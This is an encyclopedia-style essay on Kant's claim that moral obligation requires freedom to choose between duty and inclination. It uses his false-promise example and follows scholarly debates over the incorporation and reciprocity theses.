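# Kantian freedom as a condition of moral obligation: choosing between duty and inclination, and which beings can do so

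## The claim and the terms it uses

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that a moral requirement applies to a person whatever that person wants. He also held that such a requirement can apply only to a free being, meaning one that can act on a principle of reason even against its desires. Earlier philosophers had also tied morality to reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Thomas Hobbes treated moral rules as rational means of satisfying one's desires, while John Locke and Thomas Aquinas thought that reason discovers standards that exist outside the person who follows them. Kant thought the moral law comes from the rational will itself, which is why freedom is so central to his ethics.

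Kant developed this view over twelve years, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) and the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In the later works he revised several points, including his argument that we are free.

### A promise the borrower will not keep

One of Kant's examples introduces most of the terms. A woman needs money. Someone will lend it to her only if she promises to repay it by a fixed date, which she knows she will not be able to do. She wants to make the promise anyway, but she has enough conscience to ask whether it would be wrong.

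Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its own conception of a law. He calls this capacity a *will*. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, whereas a person borrowing money acts on an idea of how promises work.

The principle on which she acts is her *maxim*. A full statement of a maxim includes the person's action, situation and purpose. Her maxim is "When I believe I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, though I know I never shall, in order to get out of trouble." Kant calls a maxim subjective because it expresses what one particular person wills. An objective principle, or practical law, is one on which every rational being would act if reason had full control over desire. Two people can do outwardly the same thing on different maxims. For example, a second borrower might sign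 the same note, mistakenly believing that his salary will cover it. Kant therefore begins moral assessment with the maxim and not with the visible act.

The borrower is drawn towards the promise by *inclination*, a habitual desire arising from what a being finds agreeable, as opposed to a demand of reason. Inclination need not be selfish. If she wanted the money for a sick friend, and pity alone moved her, Kant would still call her motive inclination, because it would depend on how she happens to feel. He thinks that all our inclinations together make up the idea of happiness, and that we want nothing more strongly than happiness.

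*Duty* is the necessity of an action out of respect for the moral law. Respect is a feeling, but Kant holds that reason produces it in us when we recognise a law as valid for ourselves, while ordinary feelings come from things that attract or frighten us. If the borrower turns the loan down because lying is wrong, she acts from duty. If she turns it down because the lender would remember the lie, her action merely conforms to duty. In the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, the opening part of the 1797 work, Kant calls mere conformity *legality* and uses *morality* only for cases where the thought of duty is also the motive.

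### Two kinds of "ought"

An *imperative* expresses a command of reason and always contains an "ought". Kant gives the prohibition on lying in two versions. "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" is a *hypothetical imperative* because it prescribes a means to something the person wills. "I ought not to lie, even if it brought me no disgrace" is a *categorical imperative* because it holds whatever the person wants.

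The borrower can escape the hypothetical imperative by giving up its end, for instance because she is about to emigrate and no longer cares what her neighbours think, but nothing comparable would release her from the categorical one. A passing wish is not enough to make a hypothetical imperative apply. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has to will the end, which means committing herself to it, and it is not irrational to fail to pursue something she merely wants.

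Kant believes that every human being wills happiness by natural necessity, so no one can escape advice about happiness by giving up happiness as an end. The advice is still hypothetical, because it concerns means. An "ought" could therefore hold for every human being without being categorical. Advice about happiness is also not very reliable, because no one can be certain what would make them happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, and a long life may be a long misery.

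Observation cannot settle which kind of "ought" a person is following. Someone who decides against borrowing money on a false promise may sincerely believe that honesty stopped her, when the real reason was a half-conscious fear of exposure. Kant concedes that nobody can point to a single certain case of a person acting from duty alone. He concludes that we can show a categorical imperative is possible only by arguing a priori, that is, without relying on experience.

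### Testing the maxim

Kant reasons that a command with no condition can require only that the maxim be fit to serve as a law for everyone. His first formula of the categorical imperative is therefore to act only on a maxim you can will as universal law. The philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls turned the formula into a procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps. The steps apply to the borrower as follows.

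1. State the maxim. She will promise falsely when she needs money, in order to get it.
2. Recast it as a law of nature. Everyone who needs money now makes false promises, as regularly as unsupported stones fall, and everyone knows this.
3. Ask whether anyone could conceive of acting on the maxim in such a world. No one could. Lenders would laugh at the words "I promise to repay", so there would be no promises left to exploit. She would have to conceive of a world in which promising exists, because her plan depends on it, and in which it does not exist, because her law has abolished it.
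4. If the maxim survives the third step, ask whether a rational being could will to act on it in that world. Hers does not get this far.

A policy that fails at the third step violates a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. A policy of never helping anybody passes the third step because a world without mutual aid is conceivable, but it fails at the fourth because a person who may one day need help cannot consistently will such a world. The resulting duty is imperfect, so it requires help sometimes and to some extent.

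John Stuart Mill thought that the test makes sense only as an appeal to the consequences of everyone's adopting the maxim. Consequences do matter to the test, since its third step traces what would happen to promising. But the objection to the borrower's maxim is that her plan needs the practice her law would destroy, not that a world of liars would be unpleasant.

Kant adds that wrongdoers do not want everyone to act as they do. The borrower wants the rule of honest promising to stand, with a small exception for herself, just this once. She therefore recognises the law even while breaking it, and she breaks it from inclination, not from a rival principle she would defend. None of this proves that she has a duty. The test shows what duty would require if there is such a thing, and Kant leaves the question of whether there is to the final chapter of the *Groundwork*.

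### Autonomy and freedom

For Kant, a will has *autonomy* when it is a law to itself, which means that the person acts on a maxim because it can hold as a law for all rational beings, and not because of anything she hopes to get. This differs from everyday English, in which an autonomous person does as she pleases and a borrower who lies without consulting anybody would qualify. When a person is guided by an object she wants, such as the loan or her future credit, the law comes from the object by way of her desire. Kant calls this *heteronomy*, the condition of a will governed by something other than its own reason. A borrower who lies to get the loan acts heteronomously, and so does one who refuses to lie merely out of prudence.

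The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Kantian freedom to the political freedom of a state. A state is free when its citizens live under laws that are in some sense of their own making, and it loses that freedom when an occupying power imposes laws from outside.

Kant insists on autonomy because of the distinction between the two kinds of imperative. If the rule against lying came to the borrower from an outside source, such as a ruler or custom, she would need some interest in obeying it, a hope or a fear, and the rule would hold only if she had that interest. Kant thought earlier moral philosophers all failed because they looked for the ground of duty outside the person's own will, and so could never arrive at an unconditional command.

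*Negative freedom* is independence from determination by outside causes and desires. The borrower's need for money affects her choice but does not determine it. Geismann (2020) writes in *On the Role of Freedom in Kant's (Moral) Philosophy* that, for Kant, inclinations determine an animal's choice but only affect a human being's. *Positive freedom* is the capacity to act on a law that reason gives itself. Kant considers the negative definition unfruitful on its own, since it specifies only what does not determine the will, but he argues that the positive one follows from it.

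Ordinary self-control falls short of freedom in this full sense. Suppose the borrower resists the lie because she calculates that a ruined reputation would cost her more over ten years than the loan is worth. She has acted on reasons and resisted a strong present impulse. But Geismann describes reason in this role as only a stage director in the play of affects. She has used reason to arrange her desires, and her final end still comes from a desire. Kant thought that, as far as the bare concept of reason shows, even the most rational being in the world might always need an incentive of that sort. Moral obligation, however, requires that reason be able to settle the matter with no inclination behind it. Whether this also requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin a series of events without being determined by earlier causes, is a question about nature as much as about morals.

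### The argument in six steps

Kant defines obligation as the necessity of a free action in relation to a categorical imperative. With freedom already inside the definition, the claim that obligation presupposes freedom may look like a mere matter of words. To show that it is more than that, one has to reach it from premises that do not mention freedom. Kant never lists such premises in one place, but his works contain the material for this argument:

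1. Moral obligation holds whatever one wants.
2. An "ought" applies only to a being able to act on it.
3. Acting on it as an obligation means acting because of the law, not because of a desire.
4. So a being under obligation can act independently of its desires.
5. An "ought" also applies only to a being that may fail to follow it, because inclination moves it too.
6. So obligation presupposes a choice between duty and inclination.

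The borrower's case illustrates the first four steps. She ought not to lie, even if she wants nothing that honesty would bring her. If she ought to refuse to lie, she can. Refusing as a matter of obligation means refusing because lying is wrong. So she can refuse without a desire moving her to do so.

The fifth step adds the possibility of failure. Kant describes a *holy will*, such as God's, which by its nature wills whatever the moral law requires. The law is valid for that will too, but not as a command, and Kant says that the "ought" is out of place. The borrower faces a command because she could act against the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that conflict only has to be possible. Even if careful training brought all her desires into line with morality, honesty would still be a duty for her, since any of those desires could have conflicted with it.

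Philosophers dispute each of the premises. Followers of David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions, reject the first, and Kant admits that analysing the concept of duty cannot prove that anything corresponds to it. The second premise is the principle that "ought implies can". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *freedom of the will and the highest good*, Kant's argument of 1788 depends on this principle because he infers from our consciousness of obligation that we have the freedom needed to fulfil it. Kant says that without freedom we could not find the moral law in ourselves at all. Critics question both the second premise and the sense of "can" that it involves.

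The third premise faces a difficulty within Kant's own system, because he writes that juridical laws admit motives other than duty. Someone who pays a debt only because she fears the courts has done everything contract law requires, so it seems that a person can meet at least some obligations without acting because of the law. The fifth premise faces a difficulty too. The *Groundwork* gives two explanations of why a being might not do what is good: it may not know what is good, or it may know and adopt a contrary maxim anyway. A being that failed only through ignorance would apparently need imperatives without being moved by inclination at all.

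The word "choice" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It can describe the position human beings are in, with the moral law on one side and their desires on the other, or it can define freedom as a power to go either way. Kant rejects the second reading in 1797. He grants that experience offers plenty of examples of people choosing against the law, but he argues that the possibility of departing from it is an incapacity, and that an incapacity cannot define a power. Some recent commentators go further and hold that on Kant's theory nobody can knowingly act on an immoral maxim, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports with some doubt. If they are right, a borrower who lies must at some level have mistaken her maxim for a reasonable one.

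## What it is to choose between duty and inclination

Two borrowers turn down a loan that would require lying, one because lying is wrong and the other for fear of exposure. Outwardly they do the same thing, but Kant thinks they have made different choices. In the first chapter of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he looks for the difference by describing several people who all do what duty requires.

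### The same conduct from different motives

The first example is a shopkeeper who serves his customers honestly and charges everyone, even a child, the same price. But fair dealing is good for business where trade is brisk, so Kant sees no need to look for a further motive. He considers this an easy case because the shopkeeper has no liking for fixed prices in themselves and no special affection for his customers, and keeps to the policy only as a means to something else he wants.

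It is harder to tell duty from inclination when a person already wants to do what duty requires. Preserving one's life is a duty, for example, but nearly everyone wants to live, so Kant finds no moral content in the anxious care that most people take of themselves. He then imagines a man who has lost all taste for life through misfortune and hopeless grief, and who wishes for death but keeps himself alive because he ought to. Since the man lacks the usual inclination to live and even has an opposite one, duty is the only motive that could explain what he does.

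Kant's next example is a man who helps others because he enjoys spreading happiness, with no thought of reputation or gain. Kant finds such conduct amiable and says that it deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". He compares sympathy to the love of honour, which also leads people to do useful things when circumstances are favourable. Later, the man's own troubles leave him unmoved by the suffering of others, though he still has the means to help. He "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty, and Kant says that only now does his action have genuine moral worth. Kant then supposes that the man is cold by temperament, patient with his own pains and inclined to expect the same patience of others. He too can help from duty, so moral worth does not depend on the luck of having a warm heart. Kant reads the biblical command to love one's neighbour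 as a command to help from duty, because people can decide to help but cannot feel affection on command.

Duty is not always unpleasant, and it can require what most people would do from inclination. Kant also describes a man with gout who can either enjoy what tastes good now or protect his health. The man reckons that the pleasure is certain and the future health is not. Kant says that even if the general desire for happiness fails to move the man, he still has a duty to look after his own happiness, because misery tempts people to neglect their other duties.

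Kant withholds esteem from the cheerful helper because sympathy agrees with duty only by luck, and he calls such agreement "contingent and precarious". In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he adds that ambition, self-love and even sympathy could just as well lead a person to break the moral law. A kind man who pays for his neighbour's medicine may feel the same warmth when he helps a friend hide money from creditors. Someone who acts from duty would pay for the medicine but refuse to hide the money, because he responds to the moral difference between the two acts.

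Many readers object that we do not think better of a person who visits a sick friend out of duty than of one who goes out of affection. Kant also seems to require that affection play no part at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his defenders answer that he allows us to admire love and sympathy, and claims only that a good person treats duty as a sufficient reason when she decides what to do. Kant's wording gives the critics some support. He describes a man who loses all inclination to help others but still helps from duty, and says that the man's action has real moral worth "only then". But this man had previously acted from sympathy alone, so the example does not tell us what to think of someone who feels sympathy and would have helped without it.

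An action done from duty can therefore look the same as one that merely conforms to duty. Kant calls the first morality and the second legality. In the *Religion*, he contrasts a person of good morals, who obeys the letter of the law, with a morally good person, who obeys its spirit. Their conduct should be the same, but the law is always a sufficient incentive only for the morally good person.

### Respect, and how a law can move anyone

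If the grieving helper has no inclination to help, something else has to get him to act, and Kant says it is respect for the law. He anticipates the complaint that he is hiding behind an obscure feeling, and replies that respect is the law's effect on a person, not the source of the law's authority. The borrower first recognizes that she may not lie, and the feeling follows. Kant compares respect to fear, because we are subject to the law whether or not it suits us, and to inclination, because we impose the law on ourselves.

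Winegar notes in *An Unfamiliar and Positive Law* that respect is painful because the law restricts what we want, and elevating because the restriction comes from our own reason. Kant thinks the painful side helps explain how respect works. People naturally care about themselves, and they tend to treat their own wishes as settling what ought to happen, a tendency he calls self-conceit. Recognising the law limits their self-concern and destroys their self-conceit. The borrower may need the money as badly as before, but she can no longer treat that need as settling what she ought to do. Because this weakens an obstacle to acting on the law, Kant counts it as a positive help to acting on it.

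Kant finds the same feeling in our attitude to other people. The French writer Fontenelle said, "I bow before a great man, but my mind does not bow." Kant adds that his own mind bows, whether he likes it or not, before a humble person who is more upright than he is, because such a person shows him that obeying the law is possible. Even children, he claims in the *Groundwork*, are more impressed by an honest act when the person had nothing to gain from it. He thinks moral teachers accomplish so little because they keep adding other incentives.

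None of this explains how the thought of a law can produce a feeling. Kant admits that human reason cannot explain it, and he says the problem is the same as that of how a free will is possible. A follower of Hume might suggest that recognising a lie as wrong moves the borrower only because she already wants to be the kind of person who can justify herself to others. Children who admire honesty may likewise have picked up the admiration from their parents. Kant's examples do not rule this out, but they make the disagreement more precise. Both sides can accept that a feeling is present when someone acts from duty, but they disagree about whether the recognition can move her without a prior desire.

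### Taking an inclination into a maxim

Kant writes in the *Religion* that an incentive can determine a free will to an action "only so far as the individual has incorporated it into ...", that is, made acting on it his general rule. The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this claim the *incorporation thesis*. It implies that the borrower's decision is not settled simply by whether respect or the need for money is stronger.

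The thesis states more exactly how animal choice, which impulses determine, differs from human choice, which they only affect. Suppose a hungry dog is afraid of a stranger holding out food. Whether the dog approaches depends on which impulse is stronger. The borrower's need for money may be as strong as the dog's hunger, but it leads to a false promise only if she treats it as a reason to make one. Choi and McLear (2022), in their review *Henry E. Allison, Kant's Conception of Freedom*, trace the idea to private notes that Kant wrote before the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In them he holds that many factors incline a rational agent without determining her, and that reason supplies a "complement of sufficiency" when it takes one of them as a reason to act.

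It follows that people also act freely when they follow inclination. In *K.L. Reinhold's Account of Free Will in Relation to Kant's Religion*, Walsh (2023) emphasises this consequence because moral responsibility depends on it. The borrower who lies cannot excuse herself by saying that poverty made her do it. It is a further question whether the power to choose wrongly is part of the definition of freedom.

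Kant never explains what incorporating an incentive involves. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard writes that a reflective mind has to endorse a desire before acting on it. This fits the borrower who stops to ask whether her promise would be wrong, but it fits less well with a man who takes a second biscuit while he is talking. Favaretto (2023), in *What Is It to Incorporate an Incentive into a Maxim?*, proposes a less demanding account. A person incorporates an incentive when she takes an interest on the basis of it, which means that she represents some feature of the object as desirable and so gives it the status of a reason. Sometimes she judges that the reason is good enough, and sometimes the feature merely stands out to her. On this account, the man acts on the reason that the biscuit is tasty, without having asked himself whether it is a good reason. Reflection is then an ideal that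 rational agents should try to live up to.

A gap remains in the case for the thesis. Allison argues that we cannot regard ourselves as rational agents without assuming that we can decide which inclinations to act on. But, as the philosopher Tamar Schapiro points out, the thesis makes the stronger claim that we *must* take up an inclination to act on it. A person could have the power to stop an impulse without having to approve each one she lets through.

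Most Kant scholars accept the thesis, but several want to limit it. McCarty (2020), in *Kant's Incorporation Requirement*, says that the meaning and origin of Kant's sentence are obscure. According to Favaretto, McCarty thinks the sentence concerns a choice outside the world of experience, which appears within experience as a person's whole character. Patrick Frierson holds that human beings sometimes act directly from instinct, without a maxim, and *Kant on Moral Agency* likewise concludes that we do not always act on maxims. Sven Nyholm argues that the context of the sentence does not support applying it to every choice.

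The context matters because Kant is arguing that nobody can be morally neutral. In a footnote, he puts the argument in algebraic form, with *a* standing for a good will. If the moral law were not an incentive for us, a will that lacked goodness would be 0. But the law is an incentive, so our will can fail to agree with it only if something real opposes it, and such a will is −*a*. Since an incentive can oppose the law only when we adopt it into a maxim, the failure is our own doing. This argument concerns actions to which the moral law is relevant, so it covers the false promise but doesn't settle the case of the biscuit. Frierson's exception would be more troublesome if it extended to moral cases, because a lie blurted out in panic might then not be a free choice.

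### Which motive comes first

Kant holds that every human being adopts both the moral law and their desires as incentives. Nobody, however wicked, renounces the law like a rebel, and nobody with a body and needs stops caring about happiness. Although the incorporation thesis suggests that good people adopt the law and bad people adopt their desires, this cannot be the difference between them, since everyone would then be good and evil at once. Our inclinations are not to blame for evil either, because we did not create them and they are innocent in themselves.

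Kant concludes that the difference lies in the order of the two incentives. A good person makes the moral law the condition on which she pursues her happiness. An evil person makes her happiness the condition on which she obeys the law. Applied to the loan, these are the two maxims:

- I will get the money I need, provided that I can do it honestly.
- I will be honest, provided that I can still get the money I need.

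Both borrowers care about honesty and both want the money. If a lender offers terms they can meet, both sign and repay, and they might behave identically all their lives. The difference between them becomes visible only when they cannot get the money honestly, and the first borrower goes without the loan while the second lies. To choose between duty and inclination is therefore to decide which one to act on if they conflict, and a person can decide this long before they do.

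Someone who puts inclination before duty can still behave excellently. Kant mentions a person who tells the truth on principle because it saves her the worry of keeping her lies consistent. She may never lie, and he says that her empirical character, which appears in her conduct, is good. But her underlying character is evil because she would give up honesty for a large enough gain. Kant quotes a member of the British Parliament as saying that every man has his price, and leaves readers to decide whether this is true.

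Kant applies the seemingly extreme word "evil" even to a careful, truthful person, partly because he uses it to mean a reversed order of priorities, not malice. Wanting to do wrong because it is wrong would be devilish, and he thinks human beings are incapable of it. He also holds that a person is either good or evil by the standard of pure reason, but a mixture of the two by the standard of experience, the only one a human judge can apply.

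Kant also describes two lesser failings. A *frail* borrower sincerely resolves not to lie but gives in when the time comes. An *impure* borrower refuses to lie, but she needs the fear of exposure as well as the thought of duty to do so. Impurity makes his view of mixed motives clearer than the examples in the *Groundwork* do. A person is at fault for needing an incentive besides the law, but not for feeling sympathy or fear when the thought of duty would have been enough.

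Frailty is harder to reconcile with the incorporation thesis. Kant says that in the frail person the law is the weaker incentive when it is time to act, which seems to imply that the stronger incentive determines the act, a view he rejected. The best reply is probably that the frail borrower adopts a second maxim at that moment, allowing herself a single exception. Her lie would then still be a free act, but frailty would look less like weakness and more like a brief change of priorities.

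### Schiller's objection

The poet and dramatist Friedrich Schiller (1759–1805) wrote a joke about Kant's ethics in which a man complains that he enjoys helping his friends and therefore doubts his virtue. He is told to try to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. Schiller meant this as caricature, and his serious criticism is in the essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793).

Schiller considered himself a Kantian and agreed that reason decides what our duties are. But he thought a good action should also be beautiful to watch. In *The Aesthetical Essays*, he defines grace as beauty of form under the influence of free will, and says it can appear only in movement. A person who has to subdue her feelings to do her duty will show the strain and lack grace. Schiller also thought Kant was too suspicious. Because some people disguise bad inclinations as virtue, Kant would not let even the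 noblest person act on her feelings. A law we give ourselves then comes to feel like one that somebody else has imposed on us.

Schiller's alternative is the *beautiful soul*, in whom duty and inclination are in harmony. On Winegar's reading, the beautiful soul has developed an "inclination for duty" out of an original respect for the law, and is drawn to actions because they are duties. Schiller's example is a traveller who finds a wounded man on the road, puts down his load, says that he is obliged to help, and offers to carry the man to the next village. When the man asks what will become of the load, the traveller says that he does not know and that it hardly concerns him. Schiller holds that satisfying an impulse earns no merit, so he credits the beautiful soul for its character as a whole and not for individual actions of this kind.

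Kant replied in a footnote to the second edition of the *Religion* that he and Schiller agreed on the most important principles. He would not associate grace with the idea of duty itself, because duty involves absolute necessity. The majesty of the law inspires awe, which he distinguished from both dread and charm. But he allowed that virtue may have the graces as companions, and he thought its proper temperament was joyful. A dejected, slavish frame of mind, he wrote, never occurs without "a hidden hatred of the law".

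Commentators have usually stressed the joy in this reply. Winegar argues that the awe matters more, because joy in doing one's duty comes only to people who do it, and so could not explain why someone who fails to do it should not feel tyrannised. Everyone can feel awe at a law that comes from their own reason, and this awe gives them a starting point for learning to enjoy acting well.

Kant and Schiller also disagree less about conflict than the joke suggests. *Schiller and Kant on Grace and Beauty* interprets the harmony of duty and inclination as an aesthetic requirement, and notes that Schiller wants dignity to prevail over grace when they conflict. Schiller writes that in extreme distress the beautiful soul must become a sublime one and control its impulses by moral strength. Kant's helper is in a similar position when grief takes away his sympathy. If the traveller would still carry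 the wounded man after his enthusiasm had gone, his priorities are in the order Kant requires, and his pleasure in helping is no objection to him. If he would not, he falls short even by Schiller's account of dignity. Kant and Schiller still disagree about whether a liking for duty could ever become reliable enough to replace respect in ordinary life. Kant thinks it could not, because a creature with needs can always come to want something the moral law forbids.

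### Motives that nobody can see

Kant can say what moves the grieving helper only because the helper is an example he invented. He thinks we cannot be certain what moves real people, including ourselves. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he writes that even the most searching self-examination cannot rule out a covert impulse of self-love, and that when he looks closely at human conduct he keeps running into "the dear self". The joy he mentions in his reply to Schiller does not remove this doubt. He says that nobody can be certain of having made the good her maxim without that joy, but he does not say that a person who feels it can be certain.

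Doubt about people's motives does not change what duty requires. Kant says that we may demand pure honesty in friendship from everyone, even if there has never yet been an honest friend. But because esteem depends on the motive, we may be mistaken whenever we esteem a real person for acting from duty. We can still give the shopkeeper and the cheerful helper "praise and encouragement", since those depend on what people do.

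We can observe that an action breaks the moral law and sometimes, at least in our own case, that the person knew it did. A lender can therefore hold the borrower to account for a false promise without knowing her deepest principles. But Kant says experience never entitles us to judge with certainty that somebody is an evil person, because that would be a judgement about maxims, which we cannot observe.

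Kant is more severe about the credit people give themselves. Many have a clear conscience, he says, only because their conduct happened to do no harm. They do not ask whether they would have had the same vices as others if temperament, upbringing and circumstances had not kept them out of temptation. A wealthy woman who has never needed a loan may be sure that she would not lie to get one, but she cannot learn from her record of honest dealing which of the two maxims she holds.

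## Why Kant ties a free will to the moral law

If the six-step argument is sound, anyone who has duties must be free. In the third chapter of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also argues the converse, that anyone who is free has duties. Henry Allison calls the two claims together the *reciprocity thesis*, which says that a free will and a will under the moral law imply each other. The second claim is harder to accept, because it seems easy to imagine someone who fully controls what she does and uses that control only for her own ends.

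### From a free will to a law of its own

Kant's argument takes up two paragraphs and leaves several steps for the reader to supply. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A will is a kind of causality. It is the power by which living beings with reason bring things about.
2. Causality involves law. If one thing causes another, then given the cause, the effect must follow.
3. So a free will has a law. A lawless free will, Kant writes, would be "an impossibility".
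4. This law cannot come from nature. In nature something else always sets a cause to work, and a free will acts without such "alien causes".
5. So a free will gives itself its law, which is what Kant means by autonomy.
6. A law of this kind cannot take its content from an object of desire, since that would be heteronomy. It can require only that the will's maxims be fit to be universal laws.
7. That requirement is the categorical imperative. Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

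The third step rules out the idea that freedom is a kind of randomness. If the borrower refused to lie by pure chance, no desire would have determined her refusal, but she would have had no more control over it than over how a coin lands.

The word "alien" in the fourth step needs explaining, since the borrower's need for money is surely her own. In *Reason and autonomy in Grundlegung III* (1989), O'Neill asks why Kant counts desires, but not reasons, as alien. Many modern philosophers define autonomy as acting on desires that one endorses on reflection, a view O'Neill traces back to Mill. She argues that Kant's standard is stricter because a person's desires depend on circumstances that vary and could have been different, such as her upbringing or health, and these lead back to causes plainly outside her. A principle independent of all such circumstances would have to hold for every rational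 agent. O'Neill points out that Kant has not yet shown that reason has any authority, only that any authority it has must be the same for everyone.

Kant's argument shows only that if a will is free, it is under moral laws. He calls this "mere analysis" of the concept of freedom, and it does not show that anybody is free. A will can also be "under" moral laws without obeying them. Patten notes in *The Reciprocity Thesis in Kant and Hegel* that freedom, for Kant, is the capacity to follow moral requirements, whether or not a person uses it. If freedom required actually following them, nobody could freely do wrong.

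Schönecker (2013), in *A free will and a will under moral laws are the same*, rejects most readers' view that Kant means the law applies to every free will as a categorical imperative. The holy will supports Schönecker's position, because it is free but under no command. Kant does not introduce the inclinations that turn the law into a command until later in the chapter.

### Laws that describe and laws that prescribe

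Critics object that Kant changes the meaning of "law" during the argument. The laws in the second step state what happens whenever a certain cause is present, as when an unsupported stone falls. The moral law states what people ought to do, such as keep their promises, and people often break it. Even if every cause follows some law of nature, this does not establish how anyone should act.

In a note to his paraphrase, *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (2005), Jonathan Bennett finds a similar difficulty in Kant's use of "something else". Kant first uses the phrase for the effect, which every cause has, and then for whatever sets the cause to work, which only a heteronomous cause needs. The step to autonomy depends on keeping the two meanings apart.

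A defender can answer the objection about "law" by citing Kant's definition of a will as the capacity to act according to one's own conception of a law. The borrower's maxim helps bring about her action because she takes it as a guide. So the law that a will needs in the third step is a principle to act on, not a regularity that an observer might record. One law can also both describe and prescribe. The moral law would simply describe how a holy will acts, and Kant says that even the human "ought" "is really a volition that would be valid for every rational being" if nothing hindered its reason.

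If a law is only a principle that an agent acts on, as this reply holds, then a free agent needs some principle, but it need not be a moral one. A rule of always looking after oneself would apparently qualify. The reply therefore leaves the argument depending almost entirely on the sixth step, where Kant claims that only one law remains once desire is excluded.

### Allison's defence

Allison defended the thesis in a 1986 article, *Morality and Freedom*, and again in his book *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990). He tries to close the gap by asking what a free agent must be able to justify. Reath (1993), in *Intelligible character and the reciprocity thesis*, summarises the central reasoning, which one can set out premise by premise:

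1. A rational agent acts for reasons, so she must be able to justify what she does.
2. If she is also transcendentally free, the demand for justification extends to her most fundamental maxims.
3. Facts about her nature, including her desires, cannot justify her in adopting a fundamental maxim.
4. The only considerations left are ones that anyone can recognise as valid.
5. So she must conform to laws that hold unconditionally.

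Kant's own sixth step then completes the case.

Transcendental freedom matters for the second premise. If the borrower had only comparative freedom, her own inner states would move her, but earlier causes would have fixed those states. She could justify her maxims up to a point and then say that human beings just do want happiness. A transcendentally free agent can set that desire aside, so she also has to explain why she treats it as a reason. The third premise rests on the same thought.

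But the demand for justification could go on for ever. The borrower wants the loan to save her shop, and she wants the shop because it supports her family, and she can question that reason too. If she stops at some desire, she has accepted something she could have examined and is not fully free, but if she never stops, she never reaches a reason to act. Patten takes this problem from Christine Korsgaard, and quotes Charles Taylor's conclusion that radical freedom seems to leave no grounds for ruling any action in or out. Kant therefore needs a reason at which a free agent can stop without taking it from outside herself, and he proposes the moral law.

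### Why not consistent self-interest?

Allen Wood describes a rational egoist who always does what benefits him most and believes that everyone else has reason to do the same. The egoist is thankful that most people are too timid or too uptight to act on that reason. His principle applies to every rational agent, so it seems to be a law. But he could not will that everyone act on it, because their pursuit of their own advantage would interfere with his.

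Patten distinguishes two ways a reason can be universal. It may hold for everyone in a similar situation, or the agent may be able to will that everyone act on it. A chess player, for example, can admit that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen while hoping that he overlooks the move. The categorical imperative requires the second kind of universality, but an agent who sets aside her own desires seems to need only the first. Patten concludes that Kant has not listed all the options.

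Allison replies that the egoist's principle depends on desire. It looks reasonable only to someone whose desires already make him care about certain ends. A transcendentally free agent could ask why his own advantage should matter so much, and the egoist could answer only by citing another desire.

Patten accepts this but thinks it proves too much. If a free agent must ask what justifies egoism, she must also ask what justifies the categorical imperative. Allison treats the categorical imperative as reasonable in itself, and Patten asks why an egoist may not say the same of egoism. Reath similarly finds it unclear how a transcendentally free agent could make a reasoned choice of fundamental principles at all, and asks why, if she can, she could not choose the principle of happiness.

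A Kantian might say that the categorical imperative needs no further justification, because it only states what justification demands. Someone who asks for a reason that anyone could recognise is already testing whether her maxim holds for others. This explains why she may stop asking for reasons once she reaches the principle, but it does not rule out egoism. The egoist can offer everyone his reason, and everyone can see that it would be a reason for them too.

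Reath suggests that Allison's argument needs a richer notion of the free agent, as an autonomous and sovereign will. Korsgaard adopts a similar idea in *Morality as freedom* (1989). On Patten's reconstruction, she assumes that a free agent has a highest-order incentive to preserve her independence and would therefore reject every principle except the categorical imperative. Korsgaard writes that the moral law only states what the will must do to be autonomous: "It has to choose a law." Patten finds the same ambiguity here. An autonomous will may have to act on a reason that applies to every rational agent, but it does not follow that it must act on a maxim it could will everyone to follow. He also doubts that concern for one's own independence would lead to a principle that protects other people.

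Patten prefers the argument of G. W. F. Hegel, the German philosopher who criticised Kant's ethics but kept much of its conception of freedom. For Hegel, a free agent need not justify her aim of remaining free, since she would not examine her desires if she did not already value that aim. But people become free agents through education, and they remain free agents only among others who recognise them as free. Such a community lasts only if its members accept the duties of family, economic life and the state. This gives an egoist a reason to care whether the institutions around him survive, but a weaker reason to be honest on every occasion, because one undetected false promise will not destroy a community. The argument also makes duty depend on what Patten calls an ordinary desire, the desire for freedom, and Kant would regard an obligation based on such a desire as heteronomous.

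The egoist therefore remains a serious problem for the reciprocity thesis. Allison gives a good reason to think a free agent cannot treat her desires as the final justification for what she does, but the further claim that she must act only on maxims she could will for everyone still needs an argument.

### Acting under the idea of freedom

Even if the reciprocity thesis is true, it places nobody under the moral law unless somebody is free. Kant does not think experience could establish that human beings are free. He also wants a result that covers every rational being, since the moral law holds for us as rational beings and not as members of a species. He therefore argues from how rational beings must think of themselves when they act.

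Kant claims that a being that can act only "under the idea of freedom" is "actually free in a practical respect". He means that all the laws inseparable from freedom are valid for this being, just as if theoretical philosophy had proved its will free. In a footnote he says that he therefore doesn't have to give the theoretical proof.

Kant then argues that every rational being with a will must act under the idea of freedom. Suppose a juror weighs the evidence and finds the defendant guilty, then learns that a drug in her coffee would have made her reach that verdict whatever the evidence was. She can no longer treat the verdict as her own judgement and, in Kant's terms, must ascribe it to an impulse. Anyone who judges must regard her reason as the author of its principles. Kant extends this point to action. Because a will is practical reason, a being with a will must regard it as free. If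 the reciprocity thesis is true, the moral law is then valid for every such being.

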